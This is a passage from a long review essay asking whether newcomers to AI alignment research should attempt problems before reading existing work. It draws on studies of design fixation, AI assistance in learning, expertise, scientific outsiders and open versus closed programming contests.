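The larger literature on problem posing doesn't fill this gap. *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners’ Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes* (Ran, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 studies and found an average benefit of 0.53 for learning mathematics, but that figure covers problem-posing programmes in general and doesn't isolate posing before instruction. The benefit was larger when learners had example problems to work from, so posing problems doesn't have to mean starting from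 nothing.

A newcomer to alignment who starts by listing questions should probably also try to answer some. MIRI's exercise for study groups includes both steps. In alignment, though, there may be nothing like the tie between Mike and Dave to show that a question was the wrong one.

### When an AI model can answer at once

Learners now have to decide whether to use an AI model before, during or after their own attempt. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes this as a new case of the "assistance dilemma", in which people with too little help get stuck and people with too much may not do the thinking that would teach them.

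In a study of about 1,000 high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and others (2025) gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with access did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on an exam without AI. It reaches a similar conclusion from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, but nobody assigned those students at random. Struggling students may ask for more help, and would then get worse results even if the help did them no harm.

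Adults may also give up sooner after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on fractions with ChatGPT or with a panel of tips. Those with ChatGPT could ask it for hints or for the whole answer. Across three experiments on mathematics and reading, AI improved performance while it was available, but afterwards people persisted less and did worse. The researchers told participants in the fractions task that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right, so someone who cares about the subject might use the model differently.

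These experiments compared having AI with not having it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested whether the timing of access matters. Its 393 participants had to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. They could use a chatbot in the first third of the session, in the last third, throughout or not at all, and they had either 10 or 30 minutes.

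People who had AI from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, the better essays came from people who started without AI, whether they got it at the end or not at all. With 30 minutes, the people who had AI from the start also remembered less of the documents. They gained little from the extra time, while the others improved considerably. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, which suggests that people can't easily tell whether early help is harming them.

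This task is closer to research than a fractions exercise is, because the participants had to weigh sources that disagreed. The study supports waiting before you use AI, if you have time. But it mainly measured essay quality, and nobody taught the participants anything afterwards. The closest evidence on learning is an earlier mathematics experiment by Harsh Kumar and others, which Zhi and colleagues summarise. Students in that experiment benefited most from an AI explanation if they had attempted the problem first.

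A more elaborate experiment provides less evidence about timing than it first appears to. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, trained a program to decide when students should get access to AI, based partly on how often they had failed a question. The 105 university students read texts about social media and answered questions. They then did a drawing task to take their minds off the material and took a test without AI.

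| AI access | Average test score out of 8 | AI requests per student |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.03 | 11.3 |
| When the program allowed it | 5.11 | 2.5 |
| Never | 5.25 | 0 |

The students with timed access did significantly better than those who always had it, but no better than those who never had it. The timed-access group also used AI far less than the group with constant access, and 43% of them didn't use it at all. The benefit may therefore have come from using AI less, regardless of when. Rotter and colleagues had strongly encouraged students to use the AI when it was available, so the group with constant access may have relied on it more than they would have at home. The researchers also assigned each session as a whole to one condition, and there were only nine sessions.

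*Ascertaining Learning* recommends that mathematics students "construct before you delegate", and compares AI with the calculator. Pupils could safely hand over calculation because they had learned arithmetic first, and because a calculator couldn't do the rest of the problem for them, as an AI model often can. The article leaves open whether people really have to build a skill before they delegate it, or only seem to because of how universities have taught mathematics.

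AI could also help newcomers who have no one to compare their attempt with existing work. A newcomer could write down a framework, then ask a model which published proposals it resembles and what problems those had. That would be closer to the discussion of pupils' solutions than to asking for an answer at the start. But none of these experiments tested such a conversation, and the model might steer the newcomer back towards familiar ideas.

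### Trying with no lesson afterwards

None of the problem-solving-first experiments described so far shows that trying to invent a concept improves people's understanding of it if no explanation follows. Most couldn't show this, because all their participants eventually had the lesson. Schwartz and Martin came closest in 2004, but their pupils who had invented measures did better only when the test included a worked example.

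A fair test of inventing alone would be hard to design, because pupils who never learn the standard deviation will do worse on questions about it than pupils who do. A researcher could instead check whether the first group had become better at tackling unfamiliar problems, but that would probably take much longer than two lessons.

The lack of evidence matters because some newcomers never get to the reading, as Kulveit said of people around LessWrong. If they want to understand alignment better, they are skipping the part of the exercise with the most evidence behind it.

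## Does seeing existing work first make new ideas less original?

People who see an example before they start tend to copy parts of it, even when told not to, which supports Turner's worry about anchoring. But in design experiments, people who had seen an example produced ideas that were more novel on average, though of fewer kinds, than people who had seen none. So the answer depends partly on whether a field needs better ideas from each person or more variety across everyone.

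### What the scores measure

The simplest originality score measures how rare an idea is among the participants, so it depends on who they are. An idea that is rare among engineers may be common among biologists.

Researchers can also count how many features an idea shares with the examples. This measures copying directly, but it treats everything else as original. For example, someone who sees a drawing of an alien with a tail and then draws a cat without one gets a good score, even though a cat is a familiar animal.

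Judges can notice creativity that a count of unusual features misses. In an experiment on drawing aliens (Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, 2012, *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*), one participant drew a plain-looking predator that lures its prey with a scent. The judges rated it as highly creative, although it had none of the features the researchers had listed as unusual. However, judges often disagree, and an idea can look new to them only because they don't know it has appeared before.

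These scores all apply to single ideas, so they don't measure the variety of a set of ideas, which can fall while average novelty rises. Suppose ten people have to protect an egg from a fall. Without an example, six suggest padding and the other four each suggest something different, which makes five kinds of idea. Ten other people first see a very odd solution, and all suggest versions of it. A judge who knows the usual answers would call all ten ideas unusual, even though they are all of one kind.

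### Copying the flaws too

David Jansson and Steven Smith published the first experiments on fixation in design in 1991. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, half of their participants saw a drawing of an example design before they began, and the other half got only a description of the problem. The tasks included designing a spill-proof coffee cup and a measuring cup for blind people.

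People who had seen the drawing were more likely to use its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been instructed to avoid. This was true of professional designers as well as engineering students. The example measuring cup also lacked an overflow device, an important feature, and people who had seen it tended to leave the device out.

That omission is close to what worries Benson-Tilsen about reading. It is harder for a newcomer to notice a question missing from a paper than to argue with a bad answer in it.

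Perhaps Jansson and Smith's participants copied because they couldn't think of another solution, or because they assumed that the researchers wanted something similar. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tried to rule out both explanations in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to invent creatures for another planet and 20 minutes to invent toys. The inventions didn't have to work. About half the students first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

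Students who had seen the example creatures put tails on 37% of their own, compared with 15% in the control group, and antennae on 17%, compared with 5%. Four legs were only slightly more common, at 19% compared with 14%. The results for toys were similar. Seeing examples didn't change how many ideas people produced, which was about three per task in both groups.

In a second experiment, with 91 students, some did another task for 23 minutes between seeing the examples and creating their own creatures. On average, each of the three features appeared in 26% of their creatures, compared with 10% for students who had seen no examples. Without the delay, the figures were 42% and 19%. The gap was therefore 16 points with the delay and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

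The third experiment tested whether people can avoid copying examples when they try. Smith and colleagues told 20 students that examples restrict creativity and asked them to make their creatures as different as possible. These students gave tails to 53% of their creatures, compared with 34% for students who got the same examples without the warning and 16% for students who got no examples. Across all three features, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant, so the warning probably didn't increase copying, but there is no sign that it reduced it.

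Learning to question assumptions, as Shah suggests, may therefore not be enough, at least if readers question them only in general terms. But none of the students practised looking for features they had copied, and that might work better than a warning.

People can also pick up a general theme from examples without copying specific features. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people example creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. The participants' own creatures then had hostile features that weren't in any of the examples. Counting copied features would miss this influence. In alignment, someone might reject every proposal in a paper and still absorb its assumption that the machine is an enemy.

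Kulkarni and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Richard Marsh and others repeated the creature task and counted every feature to see what the copied ones replaced. People who had seen examples did copy more, but they included as many unusual features as everyone else. They used fewer ordinary features, such as noses and mouths, so copied features like the tail seem to have replaced other ordinary ones.

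People who haven't seen examples still draw on what they already know. When Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals on other planets, they mostly drew symmetrical creatures with limbs and sense organs, even when he told them to use their wildest imagination. Those who said they had started from a particular animal on Earth were the least inventive. A newcomer who has read no alignment papers has still seen films about robots and may have a degree in economics. This could be why Wentworth thinks newcomers mostly arrive with the same ideas.

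### Better ideas, but fewer kinds

The broadest evidence is *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who had seen examples borrowed more from them and produced fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel. Ideas that borrowed more also tended to be better. Examples helped more when they were fewer and less common, and a single uncommon example helped most.

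Sio and colleagues suggest that an unusual example stops people from jumping between parts of a problem and leads them to search one remote part thoroughly. If they are right, a newcomer to alignment might gain more from studying one strange proposal closely than from surveying the main agendas.

The link between copying and quality is less encouraging than it looks, because people who copy a decent example will naturally produce decent solutions. Turner and Benson-Tilsen think most existing ideas in alignment are not decent solutions, and Jansson and Smith's participants also copied the flaws in their examples.

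A field may also care more about its best idea than about its average one. Suppose judges' scores for ideas are normally distributed, with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 independent ideas will then score about 5 + 2.5 × 1 = 7.5. If examples raise the average to 5.3 but shrink the standard deviation to 0.8, the best of 100 will score about 5.3 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 7.3, slightly lower even though the average rose. These numbers are invented, and a smaller range of topics doesn't have to mean a smaller range of quality. But showing that examples improve the average idea doesn't refute MIRI's argument for explorers, which is about the best of many attempts.

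Results also differ a good deal between individual studies. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar design, lists 14 things that researchers had varied and describes great variety in methods and results. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that some examples restrict people's ideas and others stimulate them. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Formulating or Fixating* that the effect of examples on problem solving depended on the computer interface that presented them.

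### Early, late or twice

Kulkarni and colleagues tested something close to the choice between reading first and thinking first. They expected late examples to inspire people as much as early ones but lead to less copying, because people would already have their own ideas. Some designers they had talked to avoided examples at the start for this reason.

The researchers recruited 81 people online to draw aliens in two seven-minute sessions. Before each session, participants spent 90 seconds either looking at three example creatures or thinking about what to draw. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the examples before the first session, the second, both or neither. The table gives averages per drawing, except in the last column.

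| Examples | Copied features | Uncommon features | Novel features | Creativity rating (out of 7) | Drawings per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 3.71 | 4.00 |
| Early | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.40 | 4.10 | 3.00 |
| Late | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 3.43 | 3.68 |
| Both times | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.54 | 4.22 | 3.00 |

Early examples increased copying and also improved the ratings. Late examples increased copying, though less clearly, and brought no benefit. The group that saw the examples twice got the best ratings.

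This counts against the advice to think first in order to be more original. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that people who begin without examples develop ideas so different from them that a short look later helps little, and that they adopt only the most obvious features. But Kosoy's newcomer does far more than look for 90 seconds, reading everything after a first attempt and then working out what the other researchers understood.

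The results are also uncertain because each group had only about 20 people, so a few good artists could have changed them. The late group's averages include drawings made before the group had seen any examples, which would partly hide an effect in either direction. People who saw examples also made fewer drawings and so spent longer on each, which may be why the judges liked their drawings better.

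The column for novel features matters most here. Kulkarni and colleagues counted tentacles and pouches as uncommon, and things hardly ever found on animals, such as propellers, as novel. Seeing examples early made uncommon features somewhat more frequent, but the groups did not differ significantly in novel features. If a new alignment framework is more like a novel feature than an uncommon one, this experiment gives no reason to think that reading early helps or harms originality.

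An experiment by Ian Tseng and others (2008) gave more support to showing people examples after they have started work. Information closely related to a design problem influenced people's ideas whether they saw it before starting or during a break. Distantly related information influenced them only if they had already started. They seem to have needed an unsolved problem in mind to see the connection. For a newcomer, this suggests reading about other fields after attempting the problem.

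### What a lesson implies about the rest

Besides the effect of memory, people might stay close to what they have seen because they conclude that there is nothing else to find. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011) by giving 85 children aged four and five a toy made of coloured pipes. One tube squeaked when pulled, and the toy also had a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror inside a pipe.

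An adult told one group of children that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. A third group saw her appear to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy.

On average, the children who had a complete lesson tried 4.0 kinds of action and found 0.7 of the three functions the adult hadn't shown them. The other groups averaged 5.3 to 6.2 kinds of action and 1.2 to 1.3 functions. The interrupted lesson is the most interesting case, because those children had seen the same knowledgeable adult make the toy squeak.

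Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were being rational. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something besides squeak. A good teacher would usually show everything, so if the toy did more, there might be only a 10% chance that she would demonstrate the squeak alone. If the toy only squeaks, she will certainly do so. After the lesson, the chance that there is more to find is

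(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If she found the squeak by accident, she would have been equally likely to stop there in either case, so the chance remains 50%. An interruption has much the same effect, because she might have been about to show something else.

In a second experiment, with 64 children, those who overheard the lesson given to another child also explored less, while those who overheard it given to a parent explored more. Bonawitz and colleagues think children assume that a lesson for another child covers what they need too, but that a lesson for an adult may leave out what the adult already knows.

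The same mistake would be natural for a newcomer whose teacher introduces the field by clearly and confidently presenting three ways of stating the alignment problem, though adults may avoid it because they know that a course leaves things out. The interrupted lesson suggests that teachers could easily guard against it by saying plainly that they don't know whether there are other ways. Bonawitz and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, delaying instruction until learners have explored for themselves, especially in areas that nobody has explored much.

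### When knowledge hides the better answer

Someone who reads for years becomes an expert, and expertise can act as what psychologists call a mental set, a habit of approaching problems in one way. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) asked 24 American students to find a word that goes with three others. For example, "home" goes with "plate", "broken" and "rest". If "shot" replaces "rest", the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan who sees "plate" is likely to think of home plate.

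On these misleading puzzles, students who knew a lot about baseball got 15% right and the others got 40%. On puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball, both groups got 50%, so the students who knew baseball weren't worse at puzzles in general. Each group had only 12 people, but Wiley found the effect again in a larger series of experiments.

Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, also describes cases from working life. In one, expert accountants who had just read about a tax law that ruled out some standard deductions were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly.

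Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), object that knowing about baseball doesn't make anyone an expert in word puzzles, so they tested chess players on chess. In their first experiment, players had to find the quickest way to win. They could win in five moves with a famous pattern called smothered mate, or in three with a less familiar solution. A second version of the position differed by one piece, which made smothered mate impossible and left only the shorter solution.

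| Players | Found the shorter win when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 50% | 100% of those who had missed it |
| Masters | 18% | 100% of those who had missed it |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (weaker club players) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
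| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

Every expert saw smothered mate first, then usually spent less than ten seconds looking for something shorter. When this familiar answer was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the loss at about three standard deviations of chess skill. With a gap that large, the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game.

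The strongest players mostly avoided this effect. All the grandmasters found the shorter win, but they may have been a little lucky, since a curve fitted to the results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding it. In a second experiment with four more natural positions, grandmasters and international masters together found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

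More knowledge therefore made experts less rigid. This is hard to apply to newcomers in alignment, because even the candidate masters were far better than the average player. Someone who has read for six months has probably learned the field's familiar solutions, as chess players learn smothered mate, but may be years from being able to look past them as a grandmaster can.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, recorded chess experts' eye movements and found that they kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to their first idea, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, argues that whichever ideas people consider first can restrict what they think of later. Someone who thinks alone before reading can therefore get stuck on their own idea. Smith also argues that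 returning to a problem in a new setting helps.

### When an AI model supplies the examples

A paper gives all its readers the same example. An AI model could give each person a different one, but its answers to similar questions are often similar.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them ask GPT-4 for a starting idea. Judges rated these writers' stories as more creative on average than the others', and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories that began with AI ideas were also more alike. The egg example has the same pattern of better individual ideas and less variety across the group.

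*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed ideas from earlier experiments and found that those from people who had used ChatGPT were less varied. Asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The users had ChatGPT throughout, so some may have submitted its answers instead of being influenced by them.

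In a better test of seeing examples first, Joshua Ashkinaze and others showed more than 800 people a set of ideas before asking for one of their own. Some sets came only from earlier participants, and others included ideas from ChatGPT. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than those who saw only human ones, though their individual ideas were no more creative. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because the study compared AI ideas with other people's ideas, not with seeing no ideas at all. Whether AI makes people think alike may depend on what they would have looked at otherwise. Talking to a model could greatly reduce variety among newcomers who would have thought alone, but might reduce it only a little among those who would all have read the same five posts.

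### From ninety seconds to months of reading

These experiments support Turner's first premise, that people stay close to ideas they have already seen. They don't support his further premise that a newcomer has a reasonable chance of doing better without seeing those ideas, and on average the design studies suggest the opposite. But nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that take less than an hour, and reading a literature differs from glancing at a drawing in ways that could change the result.

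One difference from research is that the experiments on aliens count copying but not reinvention. Students who had seen no examples still put tails on 15% of their creatures. They hadn't copied the tails from examples, but their tails were no more original than anyone else's. In research, a published idea isn't new, whether a newcomer copied it or thought of it alone. Reading probably makes copying more likely and reinvention less likely, but experiments on fixation mostly measure the effect on copying.

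Smith and colleagues also chose examples that all had the same three features. A literature whose authors share an assumption would resemble those examples, but a reader who studies assistance games and AI control together sees two different views of what the problem is. That contrast might make the assumptions easier to notice. None of these experiments tested this with anything as complicated as a framework.

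Results after a 23-minute delay are weak evidence about whether an idea from a paper still influences its reader two years later. Studies of scientists' careers are better evidence.

Finally, the literature explains why earlier proposals failed, while the drawings of aliens came with no criticism. Such explanations should help readers avoid copying flaws as Jansson and Smith's participants did. But knowing why an idea failed can also create a new kind of fixation, as Bilalić and colleagues found in their third experiment. They showed 12 chess players who specialized in one line of play a position where a standard plan works, and then one where a single changed detail makes it fail. All 12 solved both. The third position still had that detail, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, and none of the seven other players did. Most of the players considered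 the plan but dismissed it.

Something similar could easily happen in alignment. Researchers might have dropped a proposal 15 years ago because it needed a machine that could follow a description of human wishes in ordinary language, and none existed. A newcomer who knows only that the proposal failed will ignore it. One who knows why it failed can check whether the reason still holds, which is an advantage over both the first newcomer and someone who has never heard of the proposal.

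## In working science, do newcomers or insiders open new directions?

People from outside a field often open new directions in it, but they are seldom beginners, since they already know another field well. Most of the evidence for the value of a fresh perspective is about these outsiders, whereas a student advised to invent an alignment framework is usually a novice who doesn't know any field well yet.

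### Outsiders with training

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, was sure that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, found the practical solution by designing a new kind of sea clock. He was an outsider to astronomy, but he knew a great deal about mechanics and materials.

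*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses this story to introduce a modern equivalent, the website InnoCentive, where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, most of which the firms' own scientists had already failed to solve. The problems were visible to up to 80,000 people, who solved 49 of them.

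The researchers asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). They got 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. After they adjusted for other differences, such as hours worked, each step on the scale raised the estimated chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. Someone at the boundary of their field, at 4, had an estimated chance about 10 points higher than someone well inside it, at 1. In one case, a laboratory couldn't work out what a pathology meant for the safety of its product, and a specialist in protein crystallography solved the problem with methods common in her field.

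People who cite this result to show the value of outsiders may not realise how uncertain it is. The effect is only about twice its standard error of 1.7 points. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). Firms also mostly posted problems that their own experts had failed to solve. Leaving out problems that insiders' methods can solve will have made outsiders look better than they would across science as a whole.

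People also chose which problems to attempt. The average distance was 2.9, so a typical entrant thought the problem was fairly close to their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that people from very distant fields may not have entered, and that the chance of success might fall again beyond a certain distance.

Hardly any of these people were novices. About 65% had a PhD and another 19% had another advanced degree. Nearly three quarters of the winners said they had based their solutions at least partly on their own or other people's earlier ones. Winners had also worked on their solutions for 112 hours on average, compared with 33 for those who didn't win. The contests therefore offer little support for ignoring existing work, though they suggest that useful work may come from another field.

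### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each paper from an eminent scientist's laboratory in the last five years of that scientist's life, an algorithm found other articles on the same topic. This produced 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive.

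They used difference-in-differences. If publications in a subfield grew by 12% after a death, and those in the comparison subfields grew by 4% over the same years, they would attribute only the extra 8 percentage points to the death. This removes trends that affect both groups equally.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published about 9% more. The additional papers tended to be influential. The number of papers that later ranked among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't increase.

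Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, but Azoulay and colleagues add that they were "not necessarily novice scientists". Only 1.24% of articles across all the subfields were their author's first publication of any kind. This figure probably undercounts novices, because the researchers classified an article with several identified authors by the one who had worked most in the subfield, so a student's first paper with an experienced supervisor would usually not count. Still, it suggests that few novices entered these subfields on their own.

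The outsiders worked on topics that were central to the subfield, but they drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of it didn't rise. A missing citation doesn't prove that the authors hadn't read the work. The outsiders also didn't overturn the subfield's existing work. Azoulay and colleagues describe many small changes of direction within a mature science, which is much less than a new way of stating the field's main problem.

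Azoulay and colleagues think the outsiders waited because the prospect of challenging a famous figure put them off. The effect was largest where the star had been most eminent, and the stars rarely controlled money or journals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the main government panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. If the same is true in alignment, thinking before reading solves only part of the problem, because a newcomer could have a different idea and still be reluctant to challenge a well-known researcher.

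### How far away is the frontier?

A novice also has to learn enough to recognise what would be new. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising in a narrower area, but specialists need to work with others who know the rest.

Jones found signs of all these responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people, and inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The ages come from a public website that had birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors Jones searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample.

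Jones also compared fields by how much knowledge their patents rested on, counting the patents each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where this count was higher, inventors worked in larger teams and switched fields less. But inventors' average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical areas. Jones's explanation is that people are willing to spend roughly the same time learning whichever field they choose, so in a field with more to know, they learn a narrower part of it.

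The average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their noted work also rose over the twentieth century, by six years, according to a finding by Jones quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2011). In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones reports that they didn't make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age.

Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that people who invent a new paradigm are almost always either very young or very new to the field. Jones's results suggest that youth is becoming less of an advantage, at least in fields with a lot to learn. Being new to the field may still help, as it seems to have in the subfields that lost a star scientist.

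Alignment is a young field. If Wasil and Larsen were right that a newcomer can get near its frontier in six months to a year, reading first takes much less time than it would in molecular biology. But the burden-of-knowledge argument concerns established results that later work needs, and Benson-Tilsen would reply that alignment has few of those.

### Mostly familiar, with something unusual

Successful research seems to need a good deal of existing knowledge and a little that is rarely combined with it. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) analysed the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals cited in the same paper, they checked whether papers cited the two together more often than chance would predict. They estimated the chance rate by shuffling citations among papers while keeping the number of citations to and from each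 paper the same.

In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* much more often than expected by chance, and together with *Life Sciences* much less often. A paper that cites the first pair looks conventional, while one that cites the second combines journals in an unusual way.

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper highly conventional if its median pair of journals was more common than that of most other papers. They classed it as containing unusual combinations if at least a tenth of its pairs occurred less often than expected by chance. A paper could meet both criteria. The table shows how many papers of each kind from the 1990s became hits, meaning they were among the most cited 5% after eight years.

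| | With unusual combinations | With few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.3% | 2.1% |

Papers that were mostly conventional but had some unusual combinations were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to become hits. Papers with unusual combinations but no conventional base did only slightly better than average. An outsider who learns the new field and brings in one or two things from the old one might well write the more successful kind of paper. A novice could get the unusual element from a collaborator. About half the papers with three or more authors had unusual combinations, compared with 36% of single-author papers.

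Citations over eight years are an imperfect test of a new framework, though. A paper that looks familiar is easier for other researchers to use, and a really new way of stating a problem may take longer to catch on.

A reference list also doesn't show whether the authors read the literature before or after they developed their idea. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although the calculus he had developed was important in finding them. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with familiar facts about breeding dogs, cattle and birds. A newcomer could likewise develop an idea alone and connect it to the literature afterwards. The citation data therefore suggest that people should know the field's literature by the time they publish, but don't show when they should read it.

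### Two weeks with and without other people's work

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested the effect of access to existing work by giving it to some participants in a programming contest and withholding it from others. The participants wrote algorithms for Harvard Medical School to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored every submission for speed and accuracy.

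The researchers recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website for programming contests, and randomly assigned them to three groups with similar levels of skill. In the closed group, people worked alone for two weeks and could see one another's scores but not their code. In the open group, everyone could read the code of each submission as soon as it came in. The mixed group followed the closed group's rules for the first week and the open group's rules for the second, when its members could also read all the code from the first week.

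Afterwards, three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used. Boudreau and Lakhani counted each different combination of techniques as a separate approach.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
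| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but its best results were much better. Nearly everyone who submitted a solution in the open group had looked at other people's code, viewing 34 submissions on average. Most of them adopted and improved the leading approaches, while scores in the closed group went up and down as people tried things separately.

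The open group may have produced fewer approaches mostly because fewer people actively took part, rather than because seeing other people's solutions made them think alike. It produced almost exactly as many approaches per active person as the closed group, 0.58 compared with 0.59. Its active participants also reported less work, 10 hours compared with 14. They may have seen little point in working hard on something that others could copy at once. The prizes also differed, with half the money in the open group going to people whose earlier code the winners had used.

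The distribution of submissions is better evidence of convergence. Two submissions picked at random from the open group have about a 15% chance of using the same approach, compared with 10% in the closed group. When approaches are ranked by their best score anywhere in the contest, every submission in the open group used one from the top half. Participants seem to have dropped the weak approaches, which is good if the scores are right.

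Alignment researchers have no score like that. If they can see one another's frameworks, they might converge just as quickly on one that is popular or comes from someone famous. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's better results may not carry over to other problems. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises their experiment for policymakers, suggests sharing unfinished work when an effective solution already exists, and sharing only finished work when none does, so that people test a wider variety of ideas. That is a sensible guess, but the experiment didn't compare different kinds of problem.

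The mixed group came closest of the three to following Kosoy's advice to think first, then read everything and combine the two. It tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score. Its best score was lower than the open group's, but its members had one week to build on each other's work, while the open group had two.

This is some of the most encouraging evidence for a short attempt before reading, though it comes from only one group of each kind. One very good programmer whose code the others copied could have produced much of the open group's lead. The average participant had already worked on dozens of contest problems, so the closed group knew the basic tools and lacked only other people's answers to this problem. Their situation was closer to Turner's policy, which makes an exception for basic tools, than to a policy of reading nothing.

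### Kuhn on tradition and novelty

In a 1959 lecture, *The Essential Tension*, Kuhn argued that science needs both commitment to a tradition and willingness to break with it. He thought that long training in accepted methods usually prepares scientists to make discoveries. Someone who knows exactly what an experiment should show will notice when it shows something else and take the surprise seriously.

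Kuhn added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the profession as a whole has to combine the two attitudes, rather than each scientist. A field could therefore do well with many people who work within existing frameworks and a few who ignore them, even if most of those few achieve nothing.

Kuhn was describing mature sciences, and alignment may not be one. But people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic can't simply cite him in support of starting alone. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes early students of light who had no common body of beliefs to build on, so each of them started again from the foundations. Kuhn regarded them as scientists but thought their combined work amounted to less than a science. On this view, newcomers keep inventing frameworks because the field lacks a shared one, and the field improves only when enough people begin to build on the same framework.

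### Why a delay in sharing can help

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied how long a field should tolerate disagreement. In his model, published in 2010 as *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, researchers choose between two methods, one of which is better. Every round, each researcher uses the method they believe is better and records how often it works. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and choose again.

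Suppose the old method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. A researcher who tries the new method ten times has about a 17% chance of seeing it work four times or fewer. If everyone hears about such a result and believes it, they may all return to the old method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake. If only a few people hear about it, the others keep testing the new method and will probably find that it is better.

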